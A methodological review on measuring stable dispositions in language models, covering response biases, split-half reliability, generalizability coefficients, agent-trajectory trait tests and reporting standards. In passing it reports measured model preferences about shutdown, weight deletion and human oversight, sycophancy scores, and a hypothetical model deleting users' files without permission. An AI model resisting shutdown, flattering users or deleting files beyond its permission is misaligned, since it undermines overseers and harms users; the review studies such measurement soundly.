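Reverse keying doesn't remove a preference for admirable answers, since a model with that preference would agree that it is kind and disagree that it is cruel. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) reports that GPT-4's personality scores shifted toward the desirable end by an average of 0.81 points with the usual items and 0.38 points with every item reversed. In the equations above, this preference would enter the trait estimate instead of the bias estimate.

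Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tried to avoid the problem by measuring the probability that each of eight open models assigned to each of a set of replies to real users' questions. The replies came from an existing set of 520, which earlier researchers had linked to particular values and traits using ratings from 681 people. Song and colleagues then ranked the values and traits by how probable the matching replies were.

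Rankings from two questionnaires agreed well, with average Spearman correlations of 0.74 for values and 0.77 for personality traits, but correlations between the questionnaires and reply probabilities averaged only 0.11 to 0.31. Questionnaire items meant to measure the same trait also got similar scores, while the probabilities of replies linked to the same trait were no more alike than those of random groups of replies.

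Some of this gap may arise because the replies measure the traits only weakly. When Song and colleagues scored the same replies by how much people identified with them, the value behind a reply explained 8.4 percent of the variance, compared with 2.3 percent expected by chance. People's questionnaire scores did predict which replies they identified with, so the two methods are related for people in a way they don't seem to be for these models.

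Song and colleagues suspected that the models recognized what the questionnaire items measured, so they rewrote the items to make this less obvious. "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". On the personality questionnaire, the trait explained 49 percent of the variance between items before the rewrite and 24 percent after, and the share fell in all eight models. On the values questionnaire, the share fell from 53 to 43 percent, which was not statistically significant. Recognizing what the items measure therefore seems to produce part of the consistency, at least for personality.

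To decide between these accounts, a researcher could give many models the questionnaire and the varied instructions that Serapio-García and colleagues used, but without the biographies. If the models differed more in their trait estimates than in their bias estimates, and ranked in the same order across the instructions, default models would have the trait differences that Meyer and colleagues failed to find. The researcher would then need to test whether those estimates predict behavior in tasks where the trait is hard to recognize. If they don't, consistent answers may only show that the models can detect what the questionnaire is about.

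This would also need to be tried with questions designed for models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* comes close. Its items describe observable tendencies, about half are reverse-keyed, and 151 people rated a sample of the models' replies to ordinary requests. The paper still reports a gap between self-report and behavior, which suggests that better items may not be enough. However, it measured behavior with only four requests per trait, so the behavioral scores may not represent each trait well.

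### Which agreement should count

A researcher should count agreement as evidence of a disposition only across formats in which a response bias and the disposition would pull answers in opposite directions. For caution, the pairs of formats could look like this:

| Bias toward | Pair of formats | What a cautious model does |
|---|---|---|
| One letter | The sure payment is A, then B | Changes its letter |
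| High numbers | 5 means "agree", then "disagree" | Changes its number |
| Agreeing | "I avoid risky bets" and "I enjoy risky bets" | Agrees only that it avoids them |
| Admirable answers | Caution sounds responsible, then cowardly | Chooses caution both times |

Under this rule, a model's agreement with 100 paraphrases of "I avoid risky bets" adds no evidence against a habit of agreeing, though inconsistent answers would still count against the disposition. Each pair also addresses only one kind of bias. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the response scale on half of a questionnaire's items as an easier alternative to writing reversed statements. Nobody has tested this, but it should cancel a preference for high numbers, though not a preference for the word "agree".

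Failing one pair isn't conclusive, because the two statements may not be true opposites. Someone can enjoy both parties and evenings alone, and accurately agreeing with both statements would look like acquiescence. Using several pairs with different content reduces this problem.

The researcher also has to avoid averaging the two directions, which can hide a bias. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* calculates a model's accuracy separately for questions where the correct answer is yes and questions where it is no, and reports the lower figure. A model that always says yes then scores 0 instead of 50 percent on a balanced test. The same rule gives 46 percent for the gambles at the start, where the model took the sure payment 70 times in one order and 46 in the other. That is too low to support a claim that the model prefers the sure payment.

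## Which combined tests have been proposed, and what passes them?

No single criterion covered so far is enough to establish a disposition. A model that answers 4 to every question is perfectly consistent, and models can differ greatly within each format even when none of those differences carries over to other formats. Some researchers therefore require a tendency to meet several criteria at once. Zhao and colleagues used the most fully developed test of this kind, which they designed, to look for traits in the behavior of agents.

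### 318 features of agent runs

Zhao and colleagues collected 345,667 *trajectories*, the complete records of agent runs, from 21 public benchmarks rather than asking models questions. They removed unsuitable records and kept at most 30 from each combination of model, task and *harness*, the software that gives a model tools and instructions. The remaining 27,803 trajectories covered 80 models, 50 harnesses and 12 types of task, including software engineering, dialogue and office work.

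They calculated 318 features for each trajectory. For 211 of these, another model, GPT-OSS-120B, labeled what the agent was doing at each step, such as planning or evaluating a result. One of these 211 is the probability that a step with planning follows a step with evaluation. The other 107 features describe the agent's English, mostly as the share of words in categories such as "we" or expressions of certainty.

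A harness can change an agent's behavior, and different models ran in different harnesses. Zhao and colleagues adjust for this with a *mixed model*, which estimates a separate effect for each task and each harness and treats differences between models as random draws from a distribution:

feature value = overall average + task effect + harness effect + M + remainder

M is the model's own difference from the average. Without it, the estimated effect of a harness that ran mostly one model would include that model's characteristics. Zhao and colleagues subtract the estimated task and harness effects and use the adjusted values in all later tests.

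Suppose two models both normally plan in 30 percent of their steps, but one harness tells agents to write plans, which adds 20 percentage points. Model A ran in that harness 80 percent of the time and model B 20 percent, so their raw averages are 46 and 34 percent. Subtracting the harness effect makes them equal. But this adjustment assumes that a harness affects every model equally. If this one adds 30 points for model A and 10 for model B, subtracting the average effect of 20 leaves A 10 points ahead.

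### Stability, consistency and discriminability

The test has three layers. The stability layer uses split-half reliability. For every combination of model and task with at least five trajectories, Zhao and colleagues randomly split the trajectories in half and average the feature in each half. They then correlate the two sets of averages.

Each average uses only half of the trajectories, and using all of them would halve the error variance, so Zhao and colleagues apply the Spearman-Brown correction, 2r/(1 + r), to the correlation r between halves. A feature's corrected reliability, averaged over ten random splits, must be at least 0.70, which corresponds to r = 0.54.

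Split-half reliability can be too high if the two halves share material. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) reports reliabilities of 0.959 and 0.991 for two measures of when models decide to act, using random halves of the records. The reliabilities fell to 0.906 and 0.973 when all questions about the same situation were kept in the same half. Zhao and colleagues assign trajectories to halves individually, so runs of the same benchmark problem can end up in both.

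For the *consistency* layer, Zhao and colleagues correlate the models' averages on each pair of tasks that share at least four models, then average these correlations. To pass, a feature needs an average correlation of at least 0.30. Four models is a very low minimum, because if scores are normally distributed and unrelated across tasks, a correlation based on four models is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1.

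A low correlation between two sets of scores can also come from noise within each set. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), which measures how irrelevant context changes a model's answers to each question, uses split-half reliability to check for this. On a benchmark of exam questions, the reliability of these changes was at least 0.75 for all eight models, so a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would appear as about 0.22. The measured correlations were near zero, so the context really did affect different questions in different models. By the same reasoning, a feature with the minimum stability of 0.70 needs a true correlation of about 0.43 between tasks for the measured correlation to reach 0.30.

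The *discriminability* layer requires a one-way ICC of at least 0.10 for a single trajectory. Of the 318 features, 179 were stable, 118 of those were also consistent across tasks, and 79 passed all three layers. These 79 include 48 of the 107 language features but only 31 of the 211 features based on labeled actions.

### Six factors

Zhao and colleagues then used factor analysis, which groups features that rise and fall together across models. The action features formed two factors, and the language features formed four. Among the action factors, *planful* models state their next action at almost every step, and *deliberate* models spend much of each step analyzing what they have just seen. Among the language factors, *talkative* models write in full sentences, *responsible* models use words like "we" and "please", *energetic* models narrate their work with phrases like "let me check", and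 *absolutist* models often use words such as "never" and "all".

Some of these names imply more than the features show. For example, a model that often writes "please" isn't necessarily responsible in the ordinary sense.

Zhao and colleagues tested how far the factors depend on any one task by repeating the whole analysis 12 times, leaving out a different task each time. They compared each factor's makeup with the original using Tucker's congruence coefficient, which is 1 when the two match exactly. Planful and deliberate appeared every time, with coefficients of at least 0.97. The language features gave four factors in only six of the 12 repeats and between three and six in the others. Absolutist was the least stable factor. Its coefficient was 0.61 when software engineering was left out and 0.76 when science was left out, and it had no counterpart when dialogue was left out. Any two of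 these analyses share at least ten tasks, so high agreement is not surprising. Deriving the factors separately from two sets of six tasks would be a harder test.

The data also seem to contain an accidental replication, because the list of factor scores has two entries for Claude Opus 4.5, one under its general name and one under a name that includes a release date. If these are the same model, their scores should be similar. On five of the factors, the entries are 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations apart, compared with about 1.1 expected for two models picked at random. On the absolutist factor, they are 3.0 standard deviations apart, which is another reason to doubt that factor.

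A more serious problem with planful and deliberate is that the labels behind them may be unreliable. Zhao and colleagues compared GPT-OSS-120B's labels with one person's on 56 steps and found an overall kappa of only 0.30, with 0.22 for planning, 0.14 for reasoning and −0.16 for evaluation. GPT-OSS-120B labeled 22 of the steps as planning, and the person labeled 11. Random labeling errors would make it harder for a feature to pass. But if GPT-OSS-120B tends to mislabel one model's writing style as planning, it will do so in every task, and the error will look like a trait of that model.

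### What the thresholds guarantee

Zhao and colleagues took their thresholds partly from convention and partly from their own data. The stability threshold of 0.70 is a common minimum for psychological tests. The consistency threshold of 0.30 comes from Mischel's claim that correlations in personality research rarely exceed that figure. The ICC threshold of 0.10 counts as a medium effect by one convention and also separated the better features from a large group with values near zero.

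Changing the stability threshold would have made little difference, since all 79 features have a stability of at least 0.85. The ICC threshold matters more, because raising it slightly would have removed the ten of 31 action features that have an ICC of 0.10 or 0.11.

An ICC of 0.10 looks very poor, but it describes a single run. By the general Spearman-Brown formula, the average of 30 trajectories would have a reliability of

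30 × 0.10 / (1 + 29 × 0.10) = 0.77

This is enough for many purposes, but only if the 30 trajectories are a random sample from all the tasks. To see why, let Var(M) be the variance between models that holds across tasks, Var(MT) the variance from models' reactions to particular tasks, and Var(E) the variance between trajectories. With n trajectories for each combination of model and task, the three layers roughly measure

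stability = (Var(M) + Var(MT)) / (Var(M) + Var(MT) + Var(E)/n)

consistency = Var(M) / (Var(M) + Var(MT) + Var(E)/n)

ICC = Var(M) / (Var(M) + Var(MT) + Var(E))

Suppose the three variances are 10, 21 and 69, and n is 30. Stability is then 0.93, consistency is 0.30 and the ICC is 0.10, so the feature only just passes. If all 30 trajectories come from one task, their average has a reliability of only 0.30 for conclusions about other tasks, because averaging doesn't reduce the variance specific to that task. Spreading them evenly over ten tasks raises the reliability to 0.69. One real feature, the share of reasoning in the last third of a run, has almost the same stability, consistency and ICC as this example, at 0.90, 0.30 and 0.11.

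A consistency of 0.30 also predicts behavior on any one task only weakly. If scores are normally distributed, two models rank in the same order on two different tasks about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. An average over 12 such tasks would have a reliability of 0.84 but would correlate at only about 0.50 with behavior on a new task. Because 0.30 is an average, a feature could reach it even if a third of the task pairs correlated at 0.90 and the rest at zero.

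Zhao and colleagues say the threshold requires features to be at least as consistent as human traits typically are. This comparison unfairly favors the models, because their correlations are between averages over many runs, while Mischel's figure often involves a person's behavior in a single situation. In the example above, two single trajectories from different tasks would correlate at only 0.10.

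The ICC layer can also reject real differences, especially when the behavior is rare. Suppose one model deletes a user's files without permission in 1 percent of its runs and another does so in 5 percent. The ICC for a single run is about 0.03, so the feature fails, even though one model deletes files five times as often as the other. A tendency that all models share also fails.

### Applying the three layers to preferences

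Because the three layers depend only on variance components, they can also be applied to Hung's study of preferences, with format in place of task and replicate in place of trajectory. With five replicates in each format, the results for the six outcomes shown earlier are:

| Outcome | Stability within a format | Consistency across formats | ICC for one answer | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.36 | All three |
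| Properties of a successor | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.22 | All three |
| Criticism | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.15 | Consistency and ICC |
| Shutdown | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.03 | None |
| Running as parallel instances | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.02 | None |
| Deletion of weights | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Stability only |

Weight deletion has the highest stability of the six and the lowest consistency, so a test of stability alone would have ranked it first. Criticism fails only because it had too few replicates, and with eight in each format its stability would rise to 0.70 without any change in the models. More features can therefore pass the stability layer in a study with more runs.

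These results again come from only five models, and the 0.37 for properties of a successor could reflect agreement only within format families.

### Reliability before validity

A second approach sets an order for collecting evidence. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Zhicheng Lin (2026) requires more evidence for stronger claims. A researcher who uses a model to classify texts mainly has to show that it agrees with human coders. To claim that the model itself has a stable pattern of behavior, the researcher must first show that the measurement is reliable and then test whether it measures what it is meant to measure.

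Lin asks for reliability across replicates and equivalent prompts, including those that differ in wording, labels, option order or punctuation. The researcher should also vary technical settings such as temperature. If others will reuse the test, the researcher also has to check it on new versions of the model, because a provider can update a model without telling anyone.

The tests come in this order because noise limits every later result. Lin (2027) explains in *From Prompts to Constructs* that a measure can't correlate with anything else more strongly than the square root of its own reliability. A personality score with a reliability of 0.40 could correlate with behavior at no more than 0.63, even if the underlying trait completely determined that behavior.

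For replicates, Lin suggests a stopping rule based on precision. The researcher repeats the test until the 95 percent confidence interval for the average score narrows to a set width, such as ±0.2 on a five-point scale. If s is the standard deviation between runs, the number of runs is roughly

n = (1.96 × s / 0.2)²

This gives 9 runs when s is 0.3, 24 when it is 0.5 and 96 when it is 1. The rule doesn't guarantee that the scores can distinguish between models. An interval of ±0.2 implies an error variance of about 0.01. The reliability is then 0.96 if the models' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.5, but only 0.50 if that standard deviation is 0.1.

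At temperature zero, the rule can be satisfied almost immediately, whatever effect the format has. A researcher could instead apply the rule to formats, adding new ones until the interval for the average across formats is narrow enough. This takes about 16 formats if the format averages have a standard deviation of 0.4.

Once a measurement is reliable, Lin requires several kinds of evidence that it is valid, including evidence on whether the items group together as the theory predicts, what information in the prompt the model responds to, and whether scores predict behavior. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) has similar requirements, for example that a test of sycophancy shouldn't merely measure politeness. Its criteria also include whether a test works the same way across models, languages and deployment settings.

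*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* describes classifiers that identify models from their questionnaire answers. The classifiers did worse when they were trained in Chinese and tested in English, or the reverse, so part of what distinguished the models was how they responded to the language. Zhao and colleagues studied language features only in English text, which is a good reason to check whether their findings hold in other languages.

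No model has passed Lin's workflow, because Lin presents it as a tutorial and collects no data. The tutorial's example is "selfhood", which Lin renames "self-referential response consistency" to avoid suggesting that a model has a self. In one item, a user writes "Tell me about quantum entanglement", which could refer to physics, a metaphor or a film. The model chooses whether to answer one interpretation, list several, ask what the user means, or briefly cover them all.

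To test equivalent prompts, Lin gives two nearly identical questions, with the same four options, about what the model does "by default" when a message has several interpretations. If the options also stay in the same order, a model that always picks B will look perfectly stable. The workflow calls for reordering the options, so a researcher who followed all of it would notice this bias.

Lin recommends McDonald's omega over Cronbach's alpha for internal consistency because omega doesn't assume that every item reflects the trait equally well. This advice is risky for language models because a response bias can raise omega, as the PaLM 62B results suggested. To deal with such biases, *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) adapts checks for over-reporting and under-reporting from clinical questionnaires. These checks had split-half reliabilities of 0.955 to 0.989 after correction, so response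 biases can be as repeatable as traits.

### Changing the judge

Zhao and colleagues used a single model to label behavior. *BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026), a set of metrics for whether models comply with a given policy, treats the choice of judge as a facet. Each metric must meet five criteria. It must describe a recognizable kind of failure, correlate at less than 0.60 with the other metrics, and change by more than 0.02 when researchers deliberately alter the behavior. It must also distinguish between at least two models and change by less than 0.05 when another judge scores the same answers.

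Rhodes and Singer's main compliance score didn't meet the last of their five criteria. The models stayed in the same order under all three judges, but one model's score varied by as much as 0.22, about two thirds of the gap between the highest and lowest scores (0.88 and 0.55). Rhodes and Singer still accept the score for comparing models, and they report the range over judges whenever they state a model's level of compliance. This is sensible, but looser than their stated rule that a metric must pass all five criteria.

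They also propose measuring whether a model still follows a rule when the request is reworded, but haven't yet done so. Their results therefore show that the ranking of models holds up when the judge changes, but not whether it holds up when the wording changes.

### False dispositions that could pass

| Proposal | Requirement | What varies | Threshold | What could pass by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
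| Zhao and colleagues, stability | Split-half reliability | Trajectory | 0.70 | Behavior specific to one task |
| Zhao and colleagues, consistency | Average correlation between tasks | Task | 0.30 | A habit limited to similar tasks, or a repeated labeling error |
| Zhao and colleagues, discriminability | ICC for one run | Trajectory and task | 0.10 | A model's reaction to a particular harness |
| Lin, replicates | Precise average score | Replicate | For example, ±0.2 on a five-point scale | An effect of one wording or option order |
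| Lin, equivalent prompts | Similar scores | Format | Left to the researcher | A response bias that all the prompts allow |
| Lin, settings and versions | Similar scores | Temperature, model version | Left to the researcher | The same response bias, if training preserves it |
| Rhodes and Singer, attribution | Similar scores from different judges | Judge | Change below 0.05 | Behavior specific to one wording |

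A feature that passes all three of Zhao and colleagues' layers can still reflect a labeling error or a reaction to a harness. Their own data could help rule out both. They could have a second model label a sample of the trajectories and keep only features for which the tested models rank in roughly the same order under both sets of labels. They could also calculate consistency between harnesses as they do between tasks, instead of only subtracting each harness's average effect.

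Lin's workflow covers more sources of error but leaves researchers to set most of the pass marks. Lin cites reliabilities of 0.70 to 0.90 as common benchmarks for human tests and calls for professional standards with agreed thresholds for language models. Until those standards exist, two researchers could follow the same steps, get the same results, and still disagree about whether to report a disposition or an artifact.

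## How certain are these coefficients, and what should a study report?

Even when researchers agree on a threshold, a study often can't show whether a tendency meets it. Many of the coefficients above come from a dozen models or fewer, and a different set of models might have given a very different result.

Suppose a researcher measures caution in eight models with two formats and finds a correlation r of 0.70 between them. The usual interval relies on Fisher's transformation, which stretches the scale so that the error is about the same size everywhere:

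z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = 0.867

standard error of z = 1 / √(number of models − 3) = 1 / √5 = 0.447

The 95 percent interval for z is 0.867 ± 1.96 × 0.447, or −0.009 to 1.744. Converted back to correlations, it runs from −0.01 to 0.94. The data are therefore consistent with anything from no correlation between the two formats to a very strong one.

G has similar intervals. In a design with one score for each model in each format, let Q be MS(models)/MS(residual). G for the average over the formats is then 1 − 1/Q, and standard tables give a plausible range for Q.

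| Models | Interval for a correlation of 0.70 | Interval for a G of 0.80, four formats |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.48 to 0.98 | 0.18 to 0.98 |
| 8 | −0.01 to 0.94 | 0.41 to 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.37 to 0.87 | 0.60 to 0.91 |

Asking each model more questions makes its own score more precise, but it doesn't add any models.

### 60,112 answers from six models

*Safety Under Scaffolding* scored 60,112 answers, but the interval for its G of 0.251, given earlier, still runs from 0 to 0.879. The study tested six models on four benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that organize a model's work, for example by splitting a question among several calls. The G comes from an analysis of whether models keep their positions on a combined safety score. That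 analysis used five of the models because Gemini 3 Pro had no sycophancy results.

The interval is wide partly because one model accounts for most of the variance between models. Claude Opus 4.6 had an overall safety rate of 80.5 percent, while the other four had rates between 66.8 and 70.5 percent. The interval comes from redrawing the five models at random with replacement, and about a third of those draws leave Opus out.

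The interaction between model and benchmark made up 58.8 percent of the random variance, so the models' ranking depended heavily on the benchmark. Even with eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks, the projected G is only 0.51. Other reasonable analyses gave 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with all six models and a method that tolerates missing cells, and 0.00 on the data before exclusions. All three intervals included zero.

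The low G is stronger evidence against a single safety score than against the stability of any one tendency. A model could be reliably unbiased and reliably sycophantic, and the difference would count as error in this analysis. But sycophancy also depended on the scaffold. A scaffold called map-reduce lowered Opus's share of non-sycophantic answers by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. It also removed the answer options from most of the prompts it sent to the model, so it changed the question format as well as the way the model worked.

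### What a zero can hide

Researchers usually replace a negative variance estimate with zero. Suppose five models each get one score in each of four formats. The true variance between models is 10 and all other variation within a format adds 40, so G for the four-format average is 10/(10 + 40/4) = 0.50. With normally distributed scores, the estimated variance between models will be negative in about 26 percent of such studies, so a reported zero can come from models that differ. If the models didn't differ at all, 16 percent of studies would still produce an estimated G of 0.50 or more.

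Replacing negative estimates with zero also biases the average upward when a study estimates the component separately for many outcomes and then averages the results, because it raises the estimates below zero and leaves the others unchanged.

A large negative estimate can also reveal a mistake. If four models score 1, 2, 3 and 4 in one format and 4, 3, 2 and 1 in another, the estimated variance between models is −1.67. Someone may have scored one format backwards, but a reader who sees only a zero would conclude that the models don't differ. Restricted maximum likelihood normally keeps variances at zero or above, so researchers with complete data should report the result of the subtraction too.

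### Formats chosen by hand

The formulas for G treat formats as a random sample, but researchers nearly always pick them by hand. No interval can correct for a kind of format that nobody considered. One remedy is to list every acceptable combination of wording, order, labels and response method, then draw from the list at random. Otherwise, the researcher can treat the formats as fixed and limit the claim to them.

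Estimates of prompt sensitivity also depend on how researchers write and run the variants. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* describes its estimate as a lower bound, because a language model wrote the paraphrases and they may resemble one another more than wordings by different researchers would. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed benchmark questions in ways meant to preserve the meaning, such as adding typos, and found that these changes could account for up to half of the variance in whether a model answered correctly. They ran each variant only once, so this share includes any variation between identical runs and is an upper bound on the effect of the changes.

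### Related models counted as independent

The main comparison by Romanou and colleagues covers eight models, including three versions of Qwen and three of Llama. Models from the same family often share training data and methods, so a third Llama model adds less information than a model from a developer not already included.

In an extreme case, the eight models in the opening example could be four pairs of near-copies. The correlation of 0.70 would then be based on only four independent models, and its interval would run from −0.80 to 0.99. Models in real families fall between copies and independent models. A researcher can account for their similarity by resampling whole families instead of single models, or by estimating a separate variance component for family. Both methods need a reasonable number of families, which many studies don't have.

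### Refusals and unreadable answers

Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 questions about shutdown in one format. The model refuses to answer 40 and objects to shutdown in 45 of the other 60, or 75 percent. If it had answered all 100, its rate of objection could have been anywhere from 45 percent, if it would have objected in none of the 40 refused cases, to 85 percent, if it would have objected in all of them. In a second format, the model answers everything and objects 55 percent of the time. Because 55 percent is within that range, the apparent 20-point effect of the format could come entirely from the refusals.

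Statistical methods that allow missing answers don't solve this problem. Restricted maximum likelihood assumes that, given the observed data, whether an answer is missing doesn't depend on what it would have been. A model that refuses the questions it finds most objectionable violates this assumption.

The rules for reading answers can also create differences between models. Llama 4 tends to reason at length before it answers, so *Safety Under Scaffolding* used the last valid answer in each reply instead of the first. This raised Llama 4's score on the bias benchmark from 76.7 to 93.0 percent and hardly changed the other models' scores. The study also found that identifying refusals by keywords would have changed four of its five exploratory findings.

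Gemini has the highest overall safety rate, at 89.2 percent, but its sycophancy results are missing, so that average leaves out the benchmark on which models scored lowest. A fair comparison would drop that benchmark for every model.

### Intervals from resampling and simulation

A *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by reusing the data. To generalize to other models, a researcher would:

1. Keep all the scores of each model together.
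2. Draw as many models as the study had, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Recalculate every variance component and G.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval.

This works poorly with five models. Only 126 different sets are possible, and the average set contains 3.4 different models, so drawing 10,000 sets adds little. The repeated models also make the variance between models a fifth too small on average.

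*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* recommends a *parametric bootstrap* when a facet has few levels. This method simulates new models instead of resampling the old ones. It draws the effects of models, formats, interactions and replicates from normal distributions with the estimated variances. Researchers then analyze the simulated data in the same way as the real data. With only three prompt variants, ordinary 95 percent intervals contained the true value 80 to 90 percent of the time, and the parametric bootstrap raised this to about 95 percent. The method still depends on the first estimates, so if the estimated variance between models is zero, all the simulated models will be alike and the interval will be too narrow.

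A Bayesian analysis avoids this by starting with a *prior*, a distribution of plausible values for each standard deviation. A common choice is the half-t distribution, which allows only positive values and favors small ones without ruling out large ones. The analysis then updates the prior with the data, and the middle 95 percent of the updated distribution is the interval. With five models, the prior can strongly influence the answer, so the researcher should show the results under at least two priors.

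*Simulated null data* show what an analysis finds when a particular effect is absent. Hung used them to find how large the format-dependent share would look if formats had no effect on preferences. A researcher who wants to know whether models differ at all can use a simpler version:

1. Within each format, shuffle the scores among the models. This keeps the format's average but removes any lasting difference between models.
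2. Calculate G from the shuffled scores.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and find the value that only 5 percent of the results exceed.

For normally distributed scores in four formats, that value is about 0.69 with five models and about 0.44 with twenty. A G of 0.60 from the five-model study would be weak evidence that the models differ at all. The simulated data must include as many models as the real study, because the number of models determines how well the analysis can separate a lasting profile from one that depends on the format. Hung followed this rule.

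### Recent proposals for reporting

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (April 2026) argues that the usual confidence intervals become more misleading as a benchmark grows. In one simulation, a researcher used a single prompt, judge and temperature and based the interval only on variation between items. The interval contained the true value 45 percent of the time with 20 items but 5 percent of the time with 2,000, because it had narrowed around an estimate shifted by those three choices. The simulation made the three effects similar in size by shrinking that of the prompt and enlarging those of the judge and the temperature, but the real data showed the same problem. In a safety test where three models judged 141 replies, the usual interval covered the target 80 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for one that included the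 other sources of variance.

In that safety test, 43.9 percent of the variance came from judges disagreeing about particular replies, and less than 5 percent came from wording. The share from disagreement rose to 87 percent when the analysis used log-odds instead of probabilities. Researchers should therefore report which scale they used, especially when nearly all answers are the same, as they were in this test.

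The paper recommends a pilot with at least 30 items, three prompt variants and five replicates, or 450 calls. It also recommends reporting the exact prompts, model version, temperature, number of replicates and largest variance component, and disclosing any components estimated at zero. Its simulations didn't test missing cells or data that mix refusals with ordinary answers, so its favorable results may not apply to questions that models often refuse.

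*Where Does the Noise Come From?* (Żatuchin, July 2026) calculated how many repeats, paraphrases, models and languages to use. It analyzed 12,933 answers from three models about 20 brands in eight languages. The object of measurement was the brand, and the score measured how positive each answer sounded. On the questions with repeated runs, repeats accounted for 34.8 percent of the variance, language for 31.6 percent, the interaction of brand and language for 8.6 percent, and lasting differences between brands for only 0.7 percent.

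These figures imply that repeats are a poor use of money. With eight languages, three models and 15 paraphrases, running each prompt once takes 360 queries per brand and gives a G of 0.347. Running each prompt 20 times takes 7,200 queries and raises G only to 0.365. The rule was to add languages first, then models, then paraphrases, and never to use more than five repeats.

The general argument against endless repeats is sound, but the exact numbers are not reliable enough to determine how many prompts and repeats a study needs. Żatuchin gave no uncertainty intervals. If the variance between brands were half the estimate and everything else stayed the same, G would fall from 0.347 to 0.21, and if it were double, G would rise to 0.52. The repeated data contained only three prompts, so the figures for 15 paraphrases are extrapolations. In addition, 91.9 percent of the answers scored exactly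 neutral.

The language component may come mostly from English. If seven languages had the same average and the eighth differed by 0.30 points, that difference alone would produce the whole component found in the full data. For 16 of the 20 brands, the English score differed from the score in every other language by more than 0.15. Żatuchin has not yet tested the rule on a different score, such as whether an answer names the brand at all.

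Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, withdrew an earlier set of recommendations about repeats. The first version advised 5, 10 or 15 runs per question, with G values of 0.58, 0.74 and 0.81. Those values came from artificial data that the analysis notebook had substituted for the real answers. In the real data, five runs gave a G of 0.96 across 250 different questions but 0.27 across five versions of one question, with an interval from 0 to 0.52. The corrected paper instead calculates the number of runs from a pilot:

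runs needed for a G of 0.80 = 4 × variance between runs / variance between the things compared

If the pilot's estimate of the second variance is close to zero, as it may be when the questions are similar, the formula gives a very large and very uncertain number.

### A reporting table for one study

Suppose a researcher gives 12 models the same 40 choices between a sure payment and a gamble, presenting each choice five times in each of six formats. A model's score is the percentage of choices in which it picks the sure payment. The variances below are in squared percentage points, and the 95 percent intervals assume normally distributed effects.

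| What to report | Invented study |
|---|---|
| Object of measurement | 12 models, one from each of 12 developers, with exact versions |
| Formats | 6, chosen by hand: four forced choices and two rating scales |
| Replicates | 5 for each model and format, at temperature 1 |
| Gambles | The same 40 throughout, treated as fixed |
| Variance between models | 100 (43 to 309) |
| Variance between formats | 30 (8 to 208) |
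| Model × format variance | 60 (41 to 93) |
| Variance between replicates | 25 (21 to 30) |
| G, design as run | 0.90 (0.78 to 0.97) |
| G, one new format with five replicates | 0.61 (0.37 to 0.83) |
| Index of dependability, design as run | 0.86 (0.69 to 0.95) |
| Index of dependability, one new format with five replicates | 0.51 (0.27 to 0.78) |
| G expected if models don't differ | Below 0.49 in 95 percent of simulated studies |
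| Formats left out | Free-text answers, tasks for agents, languages other than English |
| Missing data | 144 of 14,400 answers, including 120 refusals by one model in one rating format |
| Effect of those refusals | G is 0.88 if they all count as gambles and 0.89 if they all count as sure payments |

The G of 0.61 is the relevant coefficient for a developer who plans to compare models with a single prompt, but its interval includes values that indicate poor measurement and values that indicate good measurement. Because the researcher used only two response methods, they also have almost no basis for predicting how the models would rank in a third, such as a task in which an agent spends real money.

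## How much agreement is enough for a tendency to serve as ground truth?

Whether a G of 0.61 is high enough depends on what the measurement is for. A developer who wants a rough ranking of models by caution can tolerate errors that would be too large in an answer key for scoring each model's description of itself. Researchers often apply a fixed minimum instead, usually 0.70.

### Where the 0.70 comes from

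Researchers who use 0.70 as the minimum reliability often cite Jum Nunnally's textbook *Psychometric Theory* (1978). But Nunnally's minimum depended on how the score would be used, as the passage quoted in *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria* (Lance, Butts and Michels, 2006) shows. He considered 0.70 enough in the early stages of research, where modest instruments save time and energy, and 0.80 adequate for basic research, which compares groups or correlates measures. When an important decision depends on one person's exact score, he set 0.90 as the minimum and 0.95 as the standard to aim for.

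Lance and colleagues then checked how other researchers used the passage. In 11 journals from 2000 to 2004, they found 40 citations of Nunnally for the 0.70 cutoff. Only four concerned early research or the development of a new scale. Another 26 concerned basic or applied research, for which Nunnally had recommended higher reliability, and eight came from articles that used scales below 0.70 despite citing the cutoff. Nunnally also didn't say which coefficient the cutoffs apply to, although many researchers apply them to Cronbach's alpha.

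A reliability of 0.70 may therefore be enough to decide whether a tendency deserves further study. Marking a model's statement about itself right or wrong is closer to Nunnally's last case, because the verdict depends on that model's exact score.

Even 0.90 doesn't guarantee a precise score. The standard error of measurement is

standard error = standard deviation of the scores × √(1 − reliability)

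If models' caution scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and a reliability of 0.90, the standard error is 3.2 points. If the standard deviation were 5 points, the same error would give a reliability of 0.60. *Conceptions of Reliability Revisited* (2015) therefore calls it misguided to judge a test's precision for individuals by whether its reliability exceeds 0.80 or 0.90, and recommends using the standard error instead. The same objection applies to the Koo and Li bands and to the 0.70 that Zhao and colleagues require for stability.

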